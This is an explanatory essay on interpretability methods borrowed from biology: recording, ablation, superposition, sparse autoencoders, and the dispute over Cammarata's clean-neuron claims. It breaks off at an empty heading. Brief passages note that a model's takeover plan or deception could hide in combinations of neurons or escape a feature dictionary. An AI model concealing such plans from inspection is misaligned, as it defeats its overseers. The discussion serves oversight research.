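# Methods from Experimental Biology for Interpreting Neural Networks

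## Why researchers experiment on neural networks as biologists do on organisms

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of stored numbers to turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets those numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network gets from input to output, and a branch called mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in the network's inner parts. Many experiments in this branch have counterparts in biology. Researchers record from a part of a network, delete it, put it back, stimulate it, or follow it through training. They use these methods for the same reason biologists do, which is that they are studying a working system whose insides nobody designed.

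### Neurons, layers and transformers

The smallest working unit in most networks is the neuron, a short calculation that takes in several numbers and gives out one, its activation. In a common design the rule is

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are activations arriving from other neurons, the w's are weights (one for each connection) and b is a constant. Take two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and let b be −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 then give an activation of 4. Raise the second input to 6 and the sum drops to −1, so the neuron stays at zero. A positive weight excites the receiving neuron and a negative weight inhibits it, the terms that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, use for the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every input, while the activations change with each new input.

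Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In InceptionV1, neurons in the early layers respond to edges and curves. Later layers contain neurons that respond to wheels and floppy ears, and a car detector that takes input from neurons for wheels and windows.

Large language models use a design called the transformer. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

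*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use neurons to process information within each token position, and attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a blend of their information in those proportions. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a head at the final "is" might give most of its weight to "Dallas". Some head has to bring in information from earlier positions, because the model computes the next word from the vector at "is".

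Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector that it reads. It computes something from the vector and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed from the old vector

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because each layer's contribution is a separate term in a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace that term and let the remaining layers run as usual. The sum also lets influence skip layers. Lindsey and colleagues found cases in which very simple word-related activity in a model's first layer acted directly on its output.

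A component is a part of a neural network that researchers can intervene on, such as a weight, neuron, attention head or layer. Features are also components. Each feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents one property of the input. Features became popular as a unit of analysis because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

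### Growth, and why access is not understanding

Training begins with random weights. The training program shows the network a piece of text, compares the probabilities that it gave with the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, the loss L. Calculus then yields, for every weight w, the amount by which L would change if w rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

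w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gave a plainer version to Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*: the procedure strengthens connections when the answer is right and weakens them when it is wrong, billions of times over. Along the way engineers save copies of all the weights. Each copy is a checkpoint, and each is a working network that a researcher can run and test.

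People in the field call models "grown" because the training procedure doesn't specify what any neuron should do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits the phrase to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, and compares a model to a plant on a trellis. A gardener picks the species and supplies water and light but doesn't determine the plant's exact shape. Similarly, people choose a model's basic architecture, broad type of data and training algorithm, and its mechanisms emerge from these. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* calls the idea a truism but agrees with it, and compares models to steam engines, which people ran long before thermodynamics explained them.

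A researcher who holds a neural network's weights can compute every activation exactly, which no physiologist can do for an animal. These values don't by themselves explain the network, partly because there are so many of them. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and Jeffrey, in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, puts a single modern system at hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training). Bau spoke of an "embarrassment of data" because a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in minutes and has difficulty sifting them.

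Size is only part of the reason researchers experiment on neural networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, correctly completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". A researcher could print every multiplication that led to the word and still not know whether the model first worked out "Texas" or used a stored association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that it did both, and they had to suppress internal features to check. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual order of science. Physicists start from observations and look for a formalism, while interpretability researchers already have the complete formalism and use observation and experiment to find which of its variables matter.

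### Four questions from experimental biology

Bau thinks most questions about a network are about what information it holds and which of that information it uses. Biologists have separate kinds of experiment for these two questions, and two more kinds for finding out what a part can cause and how it arose.

Researchers find out which neurons are active by recording from them. Neuroscientists recording from single cells in human brains found the "Halle Berry" or "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, which responds to photographs of the actress, drawings of her and her name. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes a similar neuron in an artificial network, which fires for pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the written word. Olah and colleagues also suspected that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detected curves, so they rotated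 images that made one of the neurons fire. That neuron gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation took over, and together the family covered the full circle. They adapted several of their tests from visual neuroscience. But a recording only shows that a component's activity correlates with some property of the input, and later layers may not use that activity.

To test whether a part is needed, researchers remove or disable it. Fruit flies with a damaged version of the *eyeless* gene grow small eyes or none, which is how the gene got its name. The counterpart in a neural network is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation or weights so that the component no longer carries information. The researcher then checks a readout, which is the behaviour measured to judge the intervention, such as the probability that the model gives to "Austin".

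In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel showed that the same gene, *eyeless*, can be sufficient to produce an eye. When the laboratory switched the gene on in tissue that normally forms legs, wings or antennae, eyes grew there. Researchers run similar tests on networks in two ways. In activation patching, they copy a component's activation from one run of the network into another. In steering, they add to an activation or fix its value to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Sufficiency always depends on the surrounding system. *Eyeless* could produce an eye on a leg because the leg's cells already contained the other genes needed to build one, and the effect of a copied activation likewise depends on the layers that read it. A component can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two components can do a job alone.

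The remaining question, development, is where a part came from. In the 1970s and 1980s John Sulston and his colleagues watched the cells of the transparent worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* divide under a microscope until they could trace the adult's body cells back to the fertilised egg. Researchers can use checkpoints to trace a network's history in a comparable way. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that such histories may explain neurons that look like a jumble. Hyperdimensional illustrates his idea with a neuron that begins by firing on the letters "iy", as in "diy", and later fires on "do it yourself", which does not contain them. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would have trouble guessing the connection. The proposal is new and contested. Hindustan Times cites Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who doubts that this approach can guarantee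 a complete account of a neuron.

### One comparison, several biologies

Researchers have explicitly compared the study of neural networks to biology since at least 2020. Olah and colleagues likened their tools to the early microscope and modelled their programme on Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory. Like Schwann, they made three claims: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They knew when they chose Schwann's theory that its third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but they thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of such an error.

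*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, extended the comparison to a commercial language model. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simple training algorithms produce intricate mechanisms, much as simple evolutionary principles produce intricate organisms. They liken features to cells but warn against taking this literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between one prompt and one response, which they compare to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram.

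An attribution graph describes a "replacement model", a more readable substitute with 30 million features that only approximately reproduces the original model. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original, and the team tested its hypotheses by perturbing the original model. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases existence proofs. Like a well-described specimen in early natural history, each case shows that a mechanism occurs but gives little evidence of how common it is.

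The general press took up the theme in January 2026, when Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* quoted Josh Batson of Anthropic, who had told MIT Technology Review, "This is very much a biological type of analysis".

Some researchers think that borrowing from biology has done harm. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the word "neuron" misled early interpretability work because researchers wrongly gave artificial neurons the same standing as biological ones, which are real objects that one can measure and manipulate. This is a good reason to question the assumption that a single artificial neuron must mean something, but a weaker reason to question the experiments themselves. Researchers can measure and silence an artificial neuron quite precisely, and the results can help show whether it was a sensible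 unit to silence.

Another difficulty is that there are several analogies to assess. Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]*, collected a number of them, but he called the note "speculative and non-rigorous", said that he might not stand by it on reflection, and described himself as a lay person in biology. His analogies are inconsistent with each other. Weights are DNA in one and the body in another. A neuron is a nerve cell when the model is compared to a brain, but a gene when the model is compared to a transcription network, the web of genes that switch one another on and off.

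| The network as | What its parts correspond to | What the comparison offers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Artificial neurons are nerve cells | Findings and methods of neuroscience, such as neurons that respond to one person in any medium |
| Organism | Weights are the body; groups of components are tissues or brain regions | Dissection, comparison between models, developmental anatomy over the course of training |
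| Gene network | Neurons are genes that excite or inhibit one another | Recurring wiring patterns, or motifs |
| Ecosystem | Features are species competing for niches | Predictions about which features survive training |

Motifs, which are recurring patterns of connections, carry over from biology to neural networks more easily than the methods for finding them. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found that "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and by way of "Texas", a pattern biologists call the coherent feedforward loop. But Olah points out that many classic methods for studying motifs assume very sparse networks, with few connections, and artificial networks are not sparse by default.

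The choice of version of the analogy also changes what an experiment means, so researchers have to state which one they are using. If a network is like a brain, silencing one neuron after training is like a lesion in an adult, because everything else formed while the neuron was in place. If the neuron is like a gene, the comparison is with a knockout. A fly that lacks a gene from conception develops without it, and other genes may compensate for the loss, so the closer counterpart would be to train a new network with the neuron missing from the start. These two experiments could well give different answers about the same neuron. The ecosystem version calls for a third experiment. Olah suggests that when two circuits compute much the same thing, training gradually starves the weaker one until other circuits take over its neurons. If so, removing the stronger circuit early enough should let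 the weaker one grow in its place, and a researcher could observe this only during training.

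## Which part of a network to intervene on

A geneticist who wants to knock out a fly or mouse gene can look up the stretch of DNA it occupies in a database. Biologists still argue about where some genes begin and end, but two laboratories that knock out *eyeless* can be fairly sure they are removing the same thing. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network. A researcher has to decide what counts as a part before removing it, and that decision can change the results of experiments on the same model.

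### Weights, layers, heads and neurons

The smallest deletion a researcher can make is to set one weight to zero, which cuts a single connection. But a large model has billions of weights, most of them hardly affect any readout on their own, and the role of each depends on the neurons at both ends of the connection. In *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (Goodfire, June 2025), Bushnaq and colleagues instead look for groups of weights that act together.

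Deleting a whole layer has the opposite problem. If the model stops answering "Austin" when a researcher removes the output of one MLP layer, something in that layer mattered, but the layer may contain thousands of neurons, and the researcher can't tell which of them were responsible. Deleting layers is still useful for narrowing a search.

Deleting an attention head blocks one route for information between positions in the text. This can show, for example, that the model needed information from "Dallas" at the final "is", but not whether that information was the name of the city, the name of the state or the fact that the word is a place. The same head may carry other information on other prompts.

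The neuron looks like the natural unit to intervene on, and there is a mathematical reason to take it seriously. An MLP layer applies the rule max(0, …) to each neuron separately, and applying it along a different set of axes would change the results. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic, calls the neuron axes a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such rule. A researcher could rotate every vector in it, adjust the weights of the surrounding layers to compensate, and get essentially the same model back. There is therefore no particular reason to treat a single number in a residual-stream vector as a meaningful part of the network, though a single MLP neuron might be one.

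Some neurons seem to have one function. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, found no meaningful secondary function in the curve neurons of InceptionV1. Edges and angles activated these neurons weakly, which the article treats as a natural extension of curve detection. Other neurons in the same network were much harder to describe. The most famous one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

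### Three features in two neurons

The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic, and superposition is the leading explanation for such neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines superposition as a strategy for representing more features than there are dimensions, which in an MLP layer means more features than neurons. A language model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, but most concepts are absent from most texts, so several can share neurons and rarely interfere with each other.

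A small invented case shows how this can work. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the text may be about boats, taxes or violins. Boats activate only neuron 1, taxes only neuron 2, and violins both. As directions, the three features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three neurons in the next layer can then recover the topic from n₁ and n₂, the activations of the pair:

boat = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

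tax = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

violin = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

Now a researcher deletes neuron 1 by fixing its activation at zero.

| Topic of the text | Normal activations | Normal result | With neuron 1 deleted | Result after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 1, 0 | boat | 0, 0 | nothing |
| Taxes | 0, 1 | tax | 0, 1 | tax |
| Violins | 1, 1 | violin | 0, 1 | tax |

Deleting neuron 1 erases the model's representation of boats and turns its representation of violins into that of taxes. A researcher who tested only texts about boats would conclude that neuron 1 is the boat neuron, and would not know why the model now treats texts about violins as texts about taxes.

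The arrangement also causes errors when no neurons are deleted. A text about the taxation of boats activates both neurons, so the next layer responds as if the text mentioned a violin. Superposition is therefore useful only if the features that share neurons seldom occur together. The interference can be much milder with thousands of neurons, because they allow a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions.

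However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If a two-neuron layer stored two features as (2, 1) and (1, 2), both neurons would respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

Genetics has a similar problem called pleiotropy, where one gene influences several traits. In phenylketonuria, a fault in one enzyme's gene stops the body from converting the amino acid phenylalanine into tyrosine. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. Patients also often have pale skin and hair, because the body makes pigment from tyrosine. A geneticist who listed these symptoms as the gene's functions would make the same mistake as the researcher with the boat neuron.

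The comparison fails because pleiotropy and polysemanticity have different causes. The enzyme has one chemical job, which has many effects because different tissues depend on it. If the superposition account is right, neuron 1 has no such single job. Boats and violins share it because there was space for both, and another training run might pair boats with something else, whereas the enzyme does the same thing in everyone who has a working copy. Pleiotropy also concerns what a gene affects, while polysemanticity concerns what activates a neuron. Finally, deleting either neuron in the example would not remove violins alone, since that feature is spread across both.

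### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are spread across neurons, a researcher would like to intervene on the features. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the original network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher runs the original network on a lot of text and records the activations of one layer. Each recording is a vector x, which the autoencoder processes in two steps.

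The encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each entry in the dictionary:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

Each number gives the strength of one candidate feature. The three formulas for boats, taxes and violins are a tiny encoder of this kind that turns two numbers into three.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. The dictionary assigns a direction to each entry, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

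x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses its weight, λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct x from hundreds of small contributions that mean nothing individually. Researchers usually also fix the length of the dictionary directions, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

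The autoencoder's entries are unlabeled, so a person or another model reads the texts on which an entry is strongest and writes a label. The researcher can then intervene by subtracting that entry's contribution, such as f₁d₁, and letting the original network continue running. In the worked example, this would remove the boat feature from the network's activations on texts about boats without affecting violins, because the encoder gives the boat feature a strength of zero when both neurons are active.

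Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a small one-layer language model, and the features seemed much easier to interpret than the neurons. According to *What are polysemantic neurons*, Olah said that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem", but other researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical.

### Dictionaries that change with the tool

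The dictionary entries a tool finds depend on the tool and its settings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same model and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The resulting dictionaries overlapped only in part, whereas we would expect two genome projects that sequenced the same fly to find largely the same genes.

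The size of the dictionary also affects which features an experimenter can intervene on. A feature in a smaller dictionary often splits into several narrower features in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, this happened to a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Deleting the broad feature is a different experiment from deleting one of the narrower ones, and neither dictionary shows which level of detail is correct.

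The loss function gives a reason to expect some of this. Suppose the activations are again (1, 1) and every dictionary direction has length 1. Rebuilding the vector from the boat and tax directions adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while using a single diagonal entry adds about 1.41. If texts about boat taxes are common enough, a dictionary with spare entries will therefore tend to learn one for the combination, whether or not the network represents the combination as a separate feature.

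Critics also object to the dictionary entries themselves. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's survey, describes features that looked precise but turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. According to the survey, attempts to use such dictionaries for practical tasks like lie detection mostly did no better than simpler methods. Autoencoders also find plausible-looking features in networks with random weights. The method assumes that features are straight directions, which some researchers now want to relax. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) in which representations follow curved shapes.

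Individual features can still be real. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the original model's behaviour changed, and it would be odd to call something with a reliable causal effect an illusion. Claims about the whole dictionary are harder to support. A researcher who finds no "deception" feature in a dictionary can't infer that the model has none, since another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one.

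### Cammarata's return to the neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 15 October 2026) argues that much of this effort rests on a misreading. Cammarata helped create the position he attacks, having co-authored *Zoom In* and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. He now thinks the network's own neurons are mostly legible units and that researchers can study them without an autoencoder. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

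His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. When he re-examined the images that activate it most, he saw that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share a V shape. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. These negative cases matter because almost any two objects have something in common, so a unifying description is of little use unless it also identifies things that should not activate the neuron. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

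Cammarata also revisits the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The team interpreted this as a way of storing the car for later recovery. But Cammarata says that no later neurons recover the car from that combination. In the example of the boats and violins, superposition is useful only because later neurons can recover the violin from the pair, so if he is right, the canonical circuit was never a case of superposition. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

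The strongest evidence in the essay may be an experiment on training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements like those engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% are in the improved one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been hard to interpret. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular cars. The experiment does test a prediction, but it covers only one family of image models, and legibility was judged by a researcher who has a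 thesis to defend.

He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's response spreads to related cases during training, as in the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself". The idea comes from a subsection of the 2021 paper behind OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which described neurons in the image model CLIP that respond to several distinct cases of one abstract theme. Other mixtures may only look like mixtures to the observer. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of base64 and some Bengali. When decoded and translated, the base64 and Bengali also turned out to be "pr" words.

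### What the audits counted

Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. In 2023, his OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he used newer AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the figure could change much more depending on what counts as one meaning.

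For Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he counted "neuron poles". Neurons in this model can take negative as well as positive values, and a pole is one end of that range. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. He says the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for voyages in general and for steam engines. An auditor could count one job or three, depending on how strong an activation must be to count.

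Thezvi warns that the 90% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable, which seems right because the models, tools and criteria all differ. The gap between them therefore shouldn't be read as a fifty-fold improvement. Counting poles also makes the result look more favourable to an experimenter than it is, because deleting a neuron removes both of its poles. Even if each pole has one clear function, a single knockout removes two functions.

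Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might, when they fire together, form part of a plan to take over the world, and inspecting either neuron alone would not reveal it. The violin example is a milder version of the same problem, because someone who knew that neuron 1 fires for boats and neuron 2 for taxes could still miss what the two do together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

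*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His figure conflicts less with Cammarata's 90% than it seems to, because labelling what a neuron responds to is much less than explaining how billions of weights turn those responses into behaviour.

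The essay had not been peer reviewed when HeadTopics reported on it, and IBTimes UK described a technical companion paper as still to come, so outsiders have had little to check the audits against. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided some independent support for working with neurons earlier in the year. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits on that finding. In a sparse basis, a few units account for a computation. Those units may each have more than one meaning, but a researcher planning a knockout may care more about having few units to delete than about labeling each one neatly.

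Deleting the cat-and-car neuron could settle part of the dispute over it. If later layers use the neuron as a detector of V shapes, removing it should also damage the network's handling of bullet trains and pool tables. If they use it only for cats and cars, removing it should not affect how the network handles the other objects, however strongly the neuron fires for them.

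## Removing a part: knockouts and ablation

Even if deleting the cat-and-car neuron made InceptionV1 fail on bullet trains, the result would show only that the network needs the neuron for that task, not what the neuron computes. Geneticists face the same limit when they interpret a knockout, an organism in which they have disabled one gene.

### What a knockout proves

A knockout can show that an organism needs a gene, but only for the trait measured, in the genetic background and conditions tested. Changing any of these can change the result. A fly with a damaged *eyeless* gene could look normal if only its wings were examined. Yeast without a gene for making the amino acid histidine cannot grow on food that lacks histidine, but grow well on food that contains it. Mice without the gene for EGFR, a receptor for growth signals, die around implantation in one strain and midway through gestation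 in another, while in a third some survive for up to three weeks after birth.

In a neural network, the background is the rest of the model and the conditions are the inputs. If deleting an attention head stops a model from completing the Dallas prompt with "Austin", we can conclude only that the model needed that head for that answer on that prompt. A deletion that does no harm is just as hard to generalise from, partly because other components may compensate.

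Claiming that a part computes a function takes more evidence. For example, a model might need one head to copy "Dallas" to the end of the prompt and an MLP layer to turn "Dallas" into "Texas" before it can reach "Austin". Deleting either would produce the same failure, although only the MLP layer maps the city to its state. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, similarly notes that ablation reveals how important a component is, but not how components act on one another.

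In an early ablation study, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) trained a network to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They divided the neurons in the second-to-last layer into ten groups, zeroed one group at a time and recorded how the robot's chosen movement changed. If removing a group shifted the movement to the right, they inferred that the group's role was to move the loop left. After comparing five separately trained networks, they sorted the groups into six types and concluded that function was clearly localised, as in a brain.

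However, they also found that removing a group shifted the movement in the same direction whatever the image showed. If a group steered left in response to left-hand bends, removing it should have mattered most on images of left-hand bends. The uniform shift suggests that the groups were mainly adding a constant to the output.

### What to put in the component's place

A geneticist can cut out a stretch of DNA and leave nothing behind. A transformer has no such null value, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. The next layer's formula needs a number from every component, and zero is a number like any other. Ablation therefore always means replacement, and its effect is a difference between two runs:

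effect = loss with the replacement − loss of the intact network

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current input. Four kinds of replacement meet this condition.

| Replacement | How the researcher chooses it | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Fixes the activation at 0 | A value that the component may never have produced |
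| Mean | Averages the activation over many inputs | A middling value, which may also never have occurred |
| Resampled value | Copies the activation from another input, picked at random | A real value that belongs to the wrong input |
| Optimised constant | Searches for the constant that does least damage on the task | The value that best fits the rest of the network |

The choice matters most for a component whose activation hardly varies. Take a neuron that always outputs about 5. A neuron in the next layer adds this activation, n, to another activation, x, and subtracts 5:

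output = max(0, n + x − 5)

Let x be 0 on text A and 3 on text B.

| Treatment of the first neuron | Output on text A | Output on text B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (n is 5.1 on A and 4.9 on B) | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set to its mean, 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Given its value from the other text | 0 | 3.1 |

A researcher who replaced the neuron's output with zero would call the neuron essential, because the next neuron would no longer respond differently to the texts. One who replaced it with the mean would call the neuron useless. Both results reflect real properties of the neuron, which supplies the 5 that cancels the next neuron's −5 but provides almost no information about the text. An engineer could delete it, change the −5 to 0 and have a network that behaves nearly the same.

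*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, expresses the difference by splitting each activation into two terms:

activation on this input = mean + deviation on this input

Zeroing removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Large language models contain real examples of the constant neuron. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest and barely depend on the input. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest averaged about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whereas a typical activation has a size of about 0.2. Setting four of these massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear lowered the model's average score on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting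 the same four to their means instead gave a score of 68.94%. Zeroing four ordinary activations did no harm.

Other models vary in how much they depend on their massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zeroing the activations raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text to 26 million, from about 5, but raised Falcon-2-11B's only from 4.91 to 5.28. Setting the activations to their mean instead left both models' perplexity unchanged. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models depend on their massive activations.

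A trained model can also depend on a constant that hurts its performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that tokens with massive activations have very similar internal representations across widely different inputs. Reducing this similarity improved performance on several tasks.

Replacing a neuron's output with its mean doesn't always do less damage than replacing it with zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that it did more damage in their image-recognition networks. A likely reason is that many neurons in such networks output zero on most images. If a neuron outputs 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, which is wrong for all ten, while zero is right for nine.

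### Why zeroing can cause damage of its own

Gradient descent adjusts later layers using only the activations that reach them during training. If a component always outputs about 5, training never penalises later layers for responding badly to 0. Zeroing the component can therefore give the next layer an input unlike any it received in training. That layer's output may then be abnormal too, and the error can grow as it passes through the rest of the network.

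Li and Janson call this damage spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which is the loss of information that later layers would have used. Spoofing happens when the replacement inserts false information. This may make the network treat one input as another, as when zeroing neuron 1 in the earlier example made it treat violins as taxes. The false information may also contradict what the other components indicate, producing a combination of activations that no training input caused.

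Gene editing has a comparable problem. The editing tool CRISPR finds its target with a short guide sequence, and it sometimes cuts a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere. If the second cut makes the animal ill, the geneticist may blame the wrong gene. In both fields, the experimenter can mistake damage from the tool for the effect of losing the target. But ablation changes only the chosen component, and the unwanted damage comes from how later layers respond to the replacement. The problem with ablation is closer to a faulty knockout in which the cell still makes a fragment of the target protein, which interferes with other proteins.

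Geneticists check for off-target cuts by repeating the knockout with a different guide RNA, since two guides are unlikely to hit the same wrong gene. Researchers can likewise repeat an ablation with a different replacement for the component's output.

Li and Janson designed the optimised constant to minimise spoofing. Any total ablation replaces the component's output with either a constant or a random value independent of the input. A random value does, on average, at least as much damage as the best constant, because an average can't be lower than the minimum. The best constant also removes all the component's information about the input, so any extra damage from another total ablation must be spoofing.

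They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from lost information.

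Researchers find the constant by gradient descent on the replacement value, keeping the network's weights fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a version that starts from the mean and runs for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

A weakness of this method is that the constant can reproduce some of the component's effect. If every test prompt had the answer "Austin", the search might find a constant that pushes the model towards "Austin", and a component that normally retrieves state capitals would look dispensable. The prompts therefore need varied answers. An optimised constant would also make the neuron that always outputs 5 look unimportant. That is correct if the researcher wants to know what information the neuron carries, but not if the researcher plans to delete the neuron and leave everything else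 unchanged.

Training can make a network more tolerant of zeroed activations. Dropout, a common training technique, sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each step. Morcos and colleagues found that small networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy on their training data until the fraction of deleted units exceeded the fraction used in training. This fits the idea that zeros are harmful when the network wasn't trained with them. Morcos and colleagues instead suggest that dropout encourages a network to keep spare copies of its information.

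### How much the choice matters in practice

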